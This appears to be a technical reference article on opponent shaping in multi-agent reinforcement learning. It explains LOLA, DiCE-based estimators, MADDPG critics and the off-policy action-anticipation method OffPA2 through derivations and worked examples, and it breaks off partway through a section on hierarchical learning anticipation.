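# Off-policy opponent shaping with learned critics

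## Background: agents that account for each other's learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents, usually neural networks, that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Because that reward also depends on what the others do, every adjustment by one agent changes the problem the others face. With most learning rules, each agent treats the others as a fixed part of the environment. Opponent shaping is a family of methods in which an agent chooses its updates based on how they change what another agent learns. "Opponent" usually means any other learning agent, even one with largely the same interests.

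*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known method of this kind. Outside small games with exact formulas, LOLA is on-policy, so the agents play fresh games with their current policies for every update and then discard the data. Researchers working on single agents had meanwhile found ways to learn off-policy, from stored experience produced by older or noisier policies, using a second network that predicts long-run reward. Off-policy opponent shaping tries to combine these methods with opponent shaping like LOLA's.

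### Markov games and naive learners

The usual formal setting is a Markov game. In state $s$, agents 1 and 2 simultaneously choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. Each agent $i$ receives a reward $r_i = R_i(s, a_1, a_2)$, and the environment draws the next state $s'$ from a distribution that depends only on $s$, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta_i$ are the policy's parameters, such as network weights. Agent $i$'s return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$, with discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

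The value function $V_i(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from the start of the game when the agents follow the policies $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The state-action value function $Q_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ is agent $i$'s expected return when the agents take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$ and then follow their policies. A critic is a learned approximation of $Q_i$.

A naive learner climbs the gradient of its own value and treats everyone else as fixed:

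$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\delta$ is the step size. If agent 2 does the same, then $\theta_2$ has already moved by the time agent 1's step takes effect.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of what goes wrong is the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell below gives agent 1's reward and then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
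|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player starts from −2, and a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. In a single round, defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets −2, whereas each would get −1 if both cooperated.

Repetition changes the incentives because a player can respond to what the other did before. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a memory of one round. The state is then the last pair of actions, or the empty state at the start, and a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the start and one for each of the four possible outcomes. One such policy, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous action. Against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation earns −1 a round, while permanent defection earns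 0 in the first round and −2 in every later one, a discounted average of $-2\gamma$. Cooperation is therefore better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the value in the LOLA experiments, the defector averages −1.92.

Naive learners seldom learn to cooperate. Across 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of them ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, which is almost complete mutual defection. This is probably because a randomly initialised opponent hardly reacts to an agent's actions, so each agent's gradient reflects the reward lost by cooperating and almost no benefit. These policies had only five parameters, but larger models can fail in the same way. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, separately on the repeated game, and they also converged to mutual defection.

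### Differentiating through the opponent's learning step

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner about to take the step

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\eta$, the prediction length, is the assumed size of that step. Instead of maximising $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, agent 1 maximises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its value after the opponent has learned. By a first-order Taylor expansion, a small step by the opponent changes agent 1's value by about

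$$(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\,\Delta\theta_2.$$

Both factors in this product depend on $\theta_1$, so differentiating it produces two terms beside the ordinary gradient:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1}_{\text{ordinary gradient}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{look-ahead term}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_1}\Delta\theta_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1}_{\text{shaping term}}.$$

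The look-ahead term adjusts agent 1's gradient for the opponent's anticipated update, and the shaping term accounts for how agent 1 can change that update. Since $\nabla_{\theta_1}\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, the shaping term combines the effect of agent 1's parameters on agent 2's gradient with the direction of change in agent 2's parameters that most increases agent 1's value.

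The published LOLA rule contains only the ordinary gradient and the shaping term. Foerster and colleagues dropped the look-ahead term because they were interested in shaping, and left its effect for later study. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) restored the term in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, and most later work uses all three terms.

A stripped-down prisoner's dilemma, small enough to work by hand, shows what each term does. Let agent 2 cooperate with probability $q$ in every round, whatever has happened before. Let agent 1 copy agent 2's previous action with probability $k$ and defect otherwise, so that $k$ measures how far it reciprocates. Agent 1 then cooperates in a fraction $kq$ of rounds, and the long-run average payoffs are

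$$V_1 = -2 - kq + 2q, \qquad V_2 = -2 - q + 2kq.$$

Agent 1's ordinary gradient with respect to $k$ is $-q$, so a naive learner stops reciprocating because it lowers its own payoff. Agent 2's predicted step is $\Delta q = \eta(2k - 1)$, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if agent 1 reciprocates more than half the time. The look-ahead term is $-\eta(2k-1)$ and the shaping term is $2\eta(2-k)$. With $k$ and $q$ both at one half, the full gradient is $-\tfrac{1}{2} + 0 + 3\eta$. If the prediction length $\eta$ is above one sixth, agent 1 reciprocates more, even though this lowers its immediate payoff, because doing so gives agent 2 a reason to cooperate.

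Look-ahead (LA) is the older method, which keeps the prediction but omits the shaping term. *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010) introduced the idea by having each player respond to a forecast of the other's strategy rather than the current one. In code, LA differs from LOLA by a single stop-gradient operation, which makes the differentiation software treat $\Delta\theta_2$ as a constant. In the hand-worked game, the LA gradient is $-(q + \Delta q)$, the negative of agent 2's predicted probability of cooperating. This is never positive, so no prediction length will make an LA agent reciprocate.

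LA is still defensible. Letcher and colleagues point out that an opponent cannot react to parameters agent 1 has not yet adopted, so the opponent's next step does not depend on the choice agent 1 is making now. LOLA's derivative accounts in advance for that choice's effect one update later, when the opponent learns against the new policy. LA also has convergence guarantees that LOLA lacks. But in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this later effect is what matters. Across 300 training runs by Letcher and colleagues, LA agents mostly defected, while LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

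The original LOLA experiments also suggest this. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, and 81% of the outcomes matched tit-for-tat, compared with about 21% for naive learners. Shaping helped both agents when a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, but it helped the LOLA agent more. The LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, while two naive learners earned −1.99 each.

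These results depend on a model of the opponent that may be wrong. The prediction length is agent 1's estimate of agent 2's learning rate, and *COLA* (2022) makes explicit that the two can differ. *COLA* also calls LOLA inconsistent whenever the opponent is not a naive learner, including when two LOLA agents play each other, because each wrongly models the other as a naive learner.

### Estimating the terms from rollouts

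With memory-one policies, the value functions of the iterated prisoner's dilemma have a closed form, so the agents can differentiate them directly. Larger games have no such closed form, so the agents have to estimate the derivatives from rollouts, which are recorded games played with their current policies.

The standard tool is the score-function identity. If $x$ comes from a distribution $p_\theta$, then

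$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

One can thus estimate how an average changes with the parameters without differentiating $f$: it is enough to weight each sampled outcome by its score, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$. For the shaping term LOLA needs the derivative of agent 2's return with respect to both agents' parameters. The log-probability of a whole game splits into a part that depends on $\theta_1$ and a part that depends on $\theta_2$, so applying the identity twice leaves a product of two scores:

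$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_2^t \Big(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_{\theta_1}(a_1^l \mid s^l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l \le t} \nabla_{\theta_2} \log \pi_{\theta_2}(a_2^l \mid s^l)\Big)^{\top}\Big].$$

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because it multiplies each reward by two sums of scores that grow longer as the game goes on. If the individual scores are independent with mean zero and variance one, the factor multiplying the reward at step $t$ has variance $t^2$, compared with $t$ for an ordinary policy gradient. At step 100, these variances are 10,000 and 100, before discounting shrinks both. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 for their LOLA rollouts, but the sampled version still did somewhat worse on the prisoner's dilemma than the exact one, at −1.17 a round with 66% tit-for-tat.

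One might hope to avoid the hand-derived formula by letting software differentiate the first-order estimator a second time. That gives wrong answers, because the usual estimator treats the sampled return as a plain number and so discards its dependence on the parameters. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, give an example with one coin flip in which the true second derivative is −4 and the repeated procedure yields −2. Their remedy is to multiply each reward by

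$$\exp\big(\tau - \bot(\tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions that led to the reward and $\bot$ is the stop-gradient operation. This factor always equals one, so it leaves the estimated return alone. Each time the software differentiates it, though, it produces the missing scores, and the result is correct on average for derivatives of any order.

LOLA-DiCE, the version of LOLA built on this device, dispenses with the Taylor expansion and simulates the opponent's learning:

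1. Play a batch of games with $\theta_1$ and the current guess $\theta_2'$ of the opponent's parameters, which starts at $\theta_2$.
2. Use that batch to take one naive learning step for the opponent, keeping the result as a function of $\theta_1$. Return to the first step if agent 1 wants to look further ahead.
3. Play one more batch with $\theta_1$ and the final $\theta_2'$, and differentiate agent 1's return through everything that came before.

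The repeated sampling is hard to avoid in this scheme because agent 1 optimizes its expected return against the updated opponent, and games against the earlier opponent follow a different distribution. Looking $K$ steps ahead therefore takes $K + 1$ batches of games for each update of agent 1, and none of them can be reused for the next update.

DiCE made the estimates much more usable. With batches of 64 on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA-DiCE agents found cooperative strategies, while the original LOLA estimator showed no stable learning at that size. The gain depended partly on subtracting a good baseline, an estimate of the average return, to reduce noise. The game also has only five states, so a small batch covers each of them many times. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) later changed the objective so that a critic could replace sampled returns, which introduces some bias, but it remains a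 score-function estimator.

Both versions of LOLA also need the opponent's parameters, since $\Delta\theta_2$ is a prediction about $\theta_2$. An agent without access to them can fit a substitute policy to the opponent's observed actions. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, where two agents move on a grid and collect coins. An agent earns one point for any coin it picks up and loses two points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With fitted substitutes, they did so about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from picking up coins indiscriminately. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so observed actions cannot determine the true weights, and the problem gets worse as the network gets larger.

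### Learning from stored experience

The other strand begins with a different kind of policy. A deterministic policy $\mu_\theta(s)$ returns a single action, typically a real number or a vector such as a motor torque. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient of its expected return is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s, a)\big|_{a = \mu_\theta(s)}\right].$$

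The slope $\nabla_a Q$ gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise the return, and $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta$ converts that direction into a change of parameters. The gradient contains no score terms and averages only over states, so estimating it takes fewer samples when actions have many dimensions. Actions must be continuous, however, so a choice between cooperating and defecting needs a continuous substitute before the theorem applies.

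Silver and colleagues also derived an off-policy version, which averages over the states that another, more exploratory policy visits. This version is approximate because it omits a term for how $Q$ changes with the policy. They warn that when a learned critic replaces the true $Q$, the update may not point in a direction that increases the objective.

To train a critic, one uses the fact that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For a stored transition $(s, a, r, s')$ the critic's target is

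$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'\big(s', \mu'(s')\big),$$

and temporal-difference learning reduces the squared gap between $Q(s, a)$ and $y$. Nothing in the target depends on why the agent took action $a$, so old transitions remain usable. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, made this work with neural networks, in an algorithm called DDPG that learned more than 20 simulated control tasks. They stored transitions in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it, which breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps. The primes in the target mark a further precaution. A network that supplies its own targets tends to diverge, so DDPG computes them with target networks, copies of the policy and the critic that follow the trained ones slowly.

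A second learner in the environment upsets this arrangement. Suppose agent 1 stores only its own actions. The chance of reaching $s'$ from $s$ after $a_1$ depends on what agent 2 was doing at the time, and agent 2 has since changed, so the stored transition describes a situation that no longer exists. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, solved this by giving the critic everyone's actions. Once both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are known, the reward and the next state no longer depend on either policy. Their algorithm, MADDPG, trains a critic $Q_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ for each agent $i$ on

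$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'\big(s', \mu_1'(s'), \mu_2'(s')\big)$$

and updates each policy with the deterministic policy gradient, using the slope of $Q_i$ in agent $i$'s own action. The target still calls for the actions that both agents would take now in $s'$, so the critic's training needs the other agent's policy or a learned copy of it.

The critics are used only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents can have conflicting rewards, as in the prisoner's dilemma. MADDPG itself is no longer widely used, according to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), but many other methods use centralised critics.

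MADDPG agents are still naive learners, because agent 1's critic accounts for what agent 2 does but not for what agent 2 is about to learn. Their critics nevertheless seem to supply the ingredients of a shaping term. LOLA uses a derivative of agent 2's return with respect to both agents' parameters, and estimating it takes fresh games and products of scores. Agent 2's critic $Q_2(s, a_1, a_2)$ is a differentiable network that takes both actions as inputs, so software can compute its mixed derivative $\nabla_{a_1}\nabla_{a_2}Q_2$, which gives the effect of one agent's action on the other's incentive. This can be done at any state in the replay buffer, with no new games and no access to $\theta_2$. *Off-Policy Action Anticipation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues, 2024) builds its method, OffPA2, on this possibility. But the critic's derivative is with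 respect to two actions in one state, not two whole policies, and tit-for-tat influences an opponent through replies that come a round later. The question is whether a shaping term built from a critic and stored transitions still captures that kind of influence.

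## How action anticipation works

A LOLA agent predicts how its opponent's parameters will change, whereas an OffPA2 agent uses a critic to predict how the opponent's action in a particular state will change. Bighashdel and colleagues connect the two predictions in their Theorem 1 by starting from a parameter update and eliminating the parameters step by step.

### From a parameter step to an action step

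Both agents have deterministic policies, so in state $s$ they take the actions $a_1 = \mu_{\theta_1}(s)$ and $a_2 = \mu_{\theta_2}(s)$. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner. If agent 2 learned from state $s$ alone, its next step would be

$$\Delta\theta_2(s) = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} Q_2\big(s, \mu_{\theta_1}(s), \mu_{\theta_2}(s)\big).$$

This is already a small departure from LOLA, which predicts one step for the whole game. Here every sampled state has its own predicted step. Agent 1 wants a high value in $s$ after the opponent has taken that step, so it follows the gradient

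$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} Q_1\big(s, \mu_{\theta_1}(s), \mu_{\theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2(s)}(s)\big)\right],$$

where $J_1$ is agent 1's objective and the average runs over the states that past, noisier behaviour visited.

To simplify the predicted step, one needs the derivative of $Q_2$ with respect to $\theta_2$. These parameters affect $Q_2$ in two ways: they determine agent 2's action in $s$, and they determine all its later actions, which also contribute to its return. The fixed-critic assumption discards the effect on later actions. Write $G_2$ for the matrix $\nabla_{\theta_2}\mu_{\theta_2}(s)$, which describes how agent 2's action in $s$ responds to its parameters. It has a row for each parameter and a column for each component of the action. The chain rule then gives

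$$\Delta\theta_2(s) = \eta\, G_2\, \nabla_{a_2} Q_2.$$

The derivation relies on the same assumption in two other places. Agent 2's step changes how it will act for the rest of the game, so $Q_1$ should change too, but agent 1 keeps using the old function. When agent 1 differentiates with respect to its own parameters, it also ignores how they affect both critics through its later actions. Bighashdel and colleagues describe the assumption as standard in off-policy learning. Silver and colleagues defended the same omission in the single-agent case using an earlier argument that it can preserve the local optima to which gradient ascent converges.

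The other assumption is that a first-order Taylor expansion adequately describes how the opponent's action responds to its parameters:

$$\mu_{\theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2(s)}(s) \approx \mu_{\theta_2}(s) + G_2^{\top}\, \Delta\theta_2(s).$$

Substituting the predicted step gives

$$\mu_{\theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2(s)}(s) \approx a_2 + \eta\, G_2^{\top} G_2\, \nabla_{a_2} Q_2.$$

If the action is a single number, the product $G_2^{\top} G_2$ is a squared length, which is also a single number and cannot be negative. Bighashdel and colleagues absorb it into the prediction length:

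$$\Delta a_2 = \hat\eta\, \nabla_{a_2} Q_2(s, a_1, a_2), \qquad \hat\eta = \eta\, \|G_2\|^2.$$

For the one-parameter policy $\mu_{\theta_2}(s) = \theta_2 s$, the gradient of the action with respect to $\theta_2$ is $s$. In the state $s = 2$, its squared length is 4, so an opponent with step size $\eta = 0.05$ has $\hat\eta = 0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$. If the action has several components, the gradient becomes a Jacobian whose product with its transpose is a matrix, and replacing that matrix with one number is a further simplification.

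Finally, agent 1 puts the predicted action into its own critic and applies the chain rule through its own policy:

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 \approx \mathbb{E}_s\left[G_1\, \nabla_{a_1} Q_1(s, a_1, a_2 + \Delta a_2)\right],$$

where $G_1 = \nabla_{\theta_1}\mu_{\theta_1}(s)$ is the corresponding matrix for agent 1. The opponent's parameters now appear only through its action $a_2$ and through $\hat\eta$. Strictly, $\hat\eta$ varies with the state and with $\theta_2$, but Bighashdel and colleagues set it to a constant that they tune by experiment, a choice they defend for small values in their Theorem 2.

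### Shaping and look-ahead with actions

The predicted change $\Delta a_2$ can itself depend on $a_1$, because agent 1's action may affect what agent 2 has an incentive to do. LOLA-OffPA2 differentiates through this dependence. To first order, the gradient with respect to agent 1's action is

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{a_1} Q_1}_{\text{ordinary gradient}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{a_1}\nabla_{a_2} Q_1)\,\Delta a_2}_{\text{look-ahead term}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{a_1}\Delta a_2)\,\nabla_{a_2} Q_1}_{\text{shaping term}},$$

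and multiplying it by $\nabla_{\theta_1}\mu_{\theta_1}(s)$ turns it into a change of parameters. These are the three terms of the full LOLA gradient, with actions in place of parameters. Since $\hat\eta$ does not depend on agent 1's action,

$$\nabla_{a_1}\Delta a_2 = \hat\eta\, \nabla_{a_1}\nabla_{a_2} Q_2.$$

The shaping term is therefore the product of the prediction length, the mixed derivative of agent 2's critic, and the slope of agent 1's critic in agent 2's action. It is zero in any state where agent 1's action does not affect agent 2's incentive, or where agent 2's action does not affect agent 1's expected return.

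LA-OffPA2 stops the gradient through the prediction and follows

$$\nabla_{a_1} Q_1\big(s, a_1, a_2 + \bot\Delta a_2\big),$$

which removes the shaping term and keeps the other two.

An implementation computes $\Delta a_2$ by differentiating agent 2's critic, evaluates agent 1's critic at $a_2 + \Delta a_2$, and differentiates the result with respect to $a_1$, so it needs neither expansion. For LOLA-OffPA2, it must also record how it computed $\Delta a_2$ so that it can differentiate that calculation. This requires critics with useful second derivatives, which is why Bighashdel and colleagues built them with smooth activation functions.

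An agent can also reason further ahead. A second-order LOLA-OffPA2 agent assumes that its opponent is a first-order LOLA-OffPA2 agent and differentiates through that opponent's learning step. Higher orders follow the same pattern, each adding a level of differentiation without requiring new games.

### A worked example

The following game, made up for this reference, is simple enough to solve by hand. It has one state and lasts one round, so there is no later play and the fixed-critic assumption holds exactly. The agents play it again and again while they learn. Each action is a real number, and the payoffs are

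$$Q_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + 2a_2, \qquad Q_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2 + a_1 a_2.$$

One can think of $a_1$ and $a_2$ as efforts. Each agent's reward includes a penalty for its own effort. Agent 1 benefits only from agent 2's effort, while agent 2 benefits more from its own effort the harder agent 1 works. Agent 2's best action is always $a_2 = a_1$.

Suppose that $a_1 = 0.5$, $a_2 = 0$ and $\hat\eta = 0.2$. The slope of agent 2's payoff in its own action is $a_1 - a_2 = 0.5$, so the predicted change is

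$$\Delta a_2 = 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1.$$

A naive agent 1 follows only the slope of its own payoff, $-a_1 = -0.5$, and reduces its effort. An LA agent also accounts for agent 2's upcoming move from 0 to 0.1. But agent 1's payoff has no term in which the two actions interact, so $\nabla_{a_1}\nabla_{a_2}Q_1 = 0$, the look-ahead term is zero, and the LA gradient is also $-0.5$.

A LOLA agent accounts for the effect of its own effort on the predicted change $\Delta a_2$. The mixed derivative of $Q_2$ is 1, so raising $a_1$ by one unit raises $\Delta a_2$ by 0.2, and each unit of $a_2$ is worth 2 to agent 1. The shaping term is therefore $0.2 \times 1 \times 2 = +0.4$, and the LOLA gradient is $-0.5 + 0.4 = -0.1$. Agent 1 still reduces its effort, but much more slowly than it would without the shaping term.

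In this game, the LOLA gradient is $-a_1 + 0.4$ for all values of $a_1$ and $a_2$, so agent 1 settles at $a_1 = 0.4$. If agent 2 is a naive learner, it follows agent 1 and settles at $a_2 = 0.4$.

| Agent 1's rule | Gradient at the start | Where learning settles | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.5 | $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| LA-OffPA2 | −0.5 | $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
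| LOLA-OffPA2 | −0.1 | $a_1 = a_2 = 0.4$ | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Both agents gain from shaping. Agent 1 could still raise its payoff from 0.72 to 0.80 in any single round by dropping its effort to zero while agent 2 stayed at 0.4. It does not, because the shaping term exactly cancels its ordinary gradient of $-0.4$.

The shaping term therefore makes learning settle away from the game's equilibrium at zero. Letcher and colleagues proved that LOLA causes this shift in general, and constructed a game in which it leaves both agents worse off. In the game here the shift helps, but where the agents end up depends on the assumed prediction length $\hat\eta$. Agent 1 settles at $a_1 = 2\hat\eta$, so doubling $\hat\eta$ doubles its effort.

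In the published algorithm, every agent uses the LOLA rule. If agent 2 also uses it here, it assumes agent 1 is a naive learner about to cut its effort by a fifth. Agent 2's gradient becomes $-a_2 + 0.8a_1$, and it settles at $a_2 = 0.32$. The payoffs are then 0.56 for agent 1 and about 0.077 for agent 2. Both are positive but lower than when agent 2 is naive, because agent 2 keeps adjusting for a cut that agent 1 never makes.

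### One pass through the algorithm

In the example, the payoff functions were given. In a larger game, the agents have to learn them, and Algorithm 1 of Bighashdel and colleagues does this with the critics, replay buffer and target networks of MADDPG. After each step of play, training runs as follows:

1. **Act and store.** Each agent adds Gaussian noise to its policy's output, so that it explores, and takes the resulting action. The buffer receives the state, all the actions, all the rewards and the next state.
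2. **Sample.** Draw a minibatch of $K$ stored transitions at random.
3. **Train the critics.** Move each agent's critic towards its MADDPG target, using the stored actions in $s$ and the target policies' actions in $s'$.
4. **Recompute the actions.** For every sampled state, replace the stored actions with those that the current policies would take, $a_i = \mu_{\theta_i}(s)$.
5. **Predict.** For each opponent $j$, compute $\Delta a_j = \hat\eta\,\nabla_{a_j} Q_j$ at the recomputed actions.
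6. **Update the policies.** Agent 1 differentiates $Q_1(s, a_1, a_2 + \Delta a_2)$ with respect to $a_1$, multiplies the result by $\nabla_{\theta_1}\mu_{\theta_1}(s)$, and averages over the minibatch. Agent 2 does the same with the roles reversed.
7. **Update the target networks.**

LA-OffPA2 differs only in step 6, where it applies the stop-gradient operator to $\Delta a_2$. With more than two agents, agent $i$ predicts each other agent's change as if the rest kept their actions fixed, then feeds all the predicted changes into its critic at once. All agents start from the actions computed in step 4, so no agent sees another's new policy before it updates its own.

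The critics learn from complete transitions in the buffer, including actions the agents would no longer take, while the policy updates use only the states. Stochastic methods correct for old actions with a reweighting called importance sampling. Silver and colleagues point out that a deterministic actor does not need this correction because its gradient does not average over actions. The critic does not need it either if it uses a suitable update.

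Step 4 differs from MADDPG, which recomputes only the learning agent's own action and takes the other agents' actions from the buffer. Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) criticised this in *FACMAC* because the stored actions may be very different from what the other agents would do now, so an agent can adapt to outdated behaviour. They tested an alternative on a cooperative game in which the reward rises only along a narrow diagonal path, so the two agents have to move together. MADDPG became stuck at a poor solution within 200,000 steps, while the alternative reliably found the best one. Because their method both recomputes all the actions and optimises them jointly, the result does not isolate the benefit of recomputing. OffPA2 adopts only the recomputing, and each agent still follows the gradient of its own critic.

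Action anticipation has a more direct reason to recompute the opponent's action, because the opponent's next learning step starts from its current policy and a prediction that starts elsewhere can have the wrong sign. In the worked example, suppose the buffer held an old action $a_2 = 1$. The slope of agent 2's payoff there is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so agent 1 would predict that agent 2's effort will fall by 0.1, although agent 2 is at zero and about to increase its effort.

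For games with discrete choices, Bighashdel and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax function, which turns a choice among options into a continuous, differentiable vector of weights. The critic receives this vector as the action, and $\Delta a_2$ is a small shift in the weights.

Some implementation details are hard to check. Bighashdel and colleagues link to a public code repository, tue-mps' *OffPA2*, but it contained only a notice that the code would follow.

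### What the agents have to know

Compared with LOLA, action anticipation removes one requirement and makes another more specific. Agent 1 no longer needs $\theta_2$. For step 5 it needs $\nabla_{a_2}Q_2$, which it can compute if it has three things:

- agent 2's critic, or agent 2's rewards so that it can train such a critic itself;
- the actions both agents took in each stored transition;
- the action agent 2 would take now in any sampled state, along with the action its target policy would take in the next state.

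LOLA already needed agent 2's rewards for its shaping term, because an agent cannot predict what another will learn without knowing the other's objective.

Agent 1 must be able to query agent 2's current policy, though it does not have to see inside it. A record of agent 2's past actions is not enough, because the algorithm evaluates the current policy in states from long ago. Bighashdel and colleagues treat this access as part of centralised training. If each agent sees only part of the state, its policy takes its own observation as input and the critics take all agents' observations.

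An agent without access to its opponent's policy could learn a copy of it. Lowe and colleagues describe how to do this for MADDPG. Before each critic update, agent 1 takes the latest samples from the buffer and adjusts the copy by one gradient step to make agent 2's observed actions more probable. An extra term rewards randomness in the copied policy. Bighashdel and colleagues do not test this with OffPA2, but action anticipation should require less of a copy than LOLA does. A LOLA agent predicts a step in the copy's weights, and observed actions cannot determine those weights. In OffPA2 the copy only has to give the right actions, because the only quantity that depends on the weights, $\hat\eta$, is a tuned constant.

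### What the prediction costs to compute

Bighashdel and colleagues also argue that predicting actions takes much less computation than predicting parameters. They consider policies and critics with $H$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons each, where $N$ is larger than the number of inputs. A backward pass, which computes a network's derivatives, then takes $O(LN^2)$ operations in either network, with $L = H + 1$. Agent 1 needs only the derivative of the opponent's critic to predict a change of action, but it also needs the derivative of the opponent's policy to predict a change of parameters. Bighashdel and colleagues multiply the operation counts for the two derivatives to get $O(L^2N^4)$ and conclude that action anticipation reduces computation by a factor of $O(LN^2)$. They presented this as a theorem in their preprint and as an argument in the text of the journal version.

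Multiplying the operation counts of the two backward passes looks wrong, because the passes run one after the other. The pass through the critic produces the vector $\nabla_{a_2}Q_2$, and a single pass through the policy then converts that vector into a change of parameters. The counts therefore add up to roughly $2LN^2$. This agrees with Silver and colleagues, who state that the computation for their update is linear in the number of policy parameters. For networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a size that Bighashdel and colleagues often use, the claimed reduction in computation is a factor of about 12,000, but adding the counts gives a factor of about two.

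The argument leaves out other computational advantages of action anticipation. Its predictions are much smaller. In one of the test games, each policy has 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 5 outputs, so a predicted change of action has 5 components, while a predicted change of parameters has 5,189, one for each weight and bias. Theorem 1 starts from a separate step for each state, so following its first equation literally would mean building a different version of the opponent's network for every state in the minibatch, which action anticipation avoids. LOLA-OffPA2 also avoids differentiating a second time through the opponent's policy. The largest computational advantage over LOLA-DiCE is probably that looking ahead takes no extra batches of games.

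### Leaders and followers in a team

LOLA and LA can do harm when the agents have the same interests, since each may wait for a move that the other does not make. Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation*, showed this in a game where two agents each choose between two options. Both receive $\alpha$ if their choices match and a lower reward $k$ if they do not. Let $g = \alpha - k$ be the cost of a mismatch, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the probabilities with which the agents choose the first option. Their common value is

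$$V = 2g\,\theta_1\theta_2 - g(\theta_1 + \theta_2) + \alpha.$$

Suppose agent 1 always chooses the second option and agent 2 always chooses the first, so that $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 = 1$. A naive agent 1 has gradient $g$ and moves towards agent 2's choice. An LA agent expects agent 2 to move towards it, to $\theta_2 = 1 - \eta g$, so its own gradient is only $g(1 - 2\eta g)$. When $g$ exceeds $1/(2\eta)$, this gradient is negative and agent 1 stays where it is. Agent 2 reasons in the same way, so the mismatch is permanent. LOLA agents have gradient $g(1 - 4\eta g)$ and can become stuck once $g$ exceeds $1/(4\eta)$, half the LA threshold. Naive learners never become stuck in this game. LA and LOLA agents do because each wrongly predicts that the other will move, and the problem is worst when mistakes are heavily penalised.

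Hierarchical learning anticipation, or HLA, gives the agents different roles. The leader assumes that the follower is a naive learner and uses the full LOLA gradient to plan its next step. The follower takes the leader's planned step as given and adapts to it, without trying to influence it. In the mismatched position above, with agent 2 as leader, the follower's gradient works out to

$$g\,(1 - 2\eta g + 8\eta^2 g^2),$$

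which is positive for every $\eta$ and $g$, so the follower always moves towards the leader's choice. Bighashdel and colleagues proved that HLA agents avoid mismatches in this game whatever the cost. They also ran 500 trials of a game with three options, in which a match on either of two options paid 10, a match on the third paid 2, and confusing the two good options brought a penalty. As the penalty grew, naive learners retreated to the safe option, and LA and LOLA agents ended up mismatched. HLA agents kept reaching the reward of 10.

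This original version of HLA needs exact derivatives of the value function. HLA-OffPA2 takes them from a single critic $Q$ for the team's common reward. With agent 2 as leader, an update has three parts:

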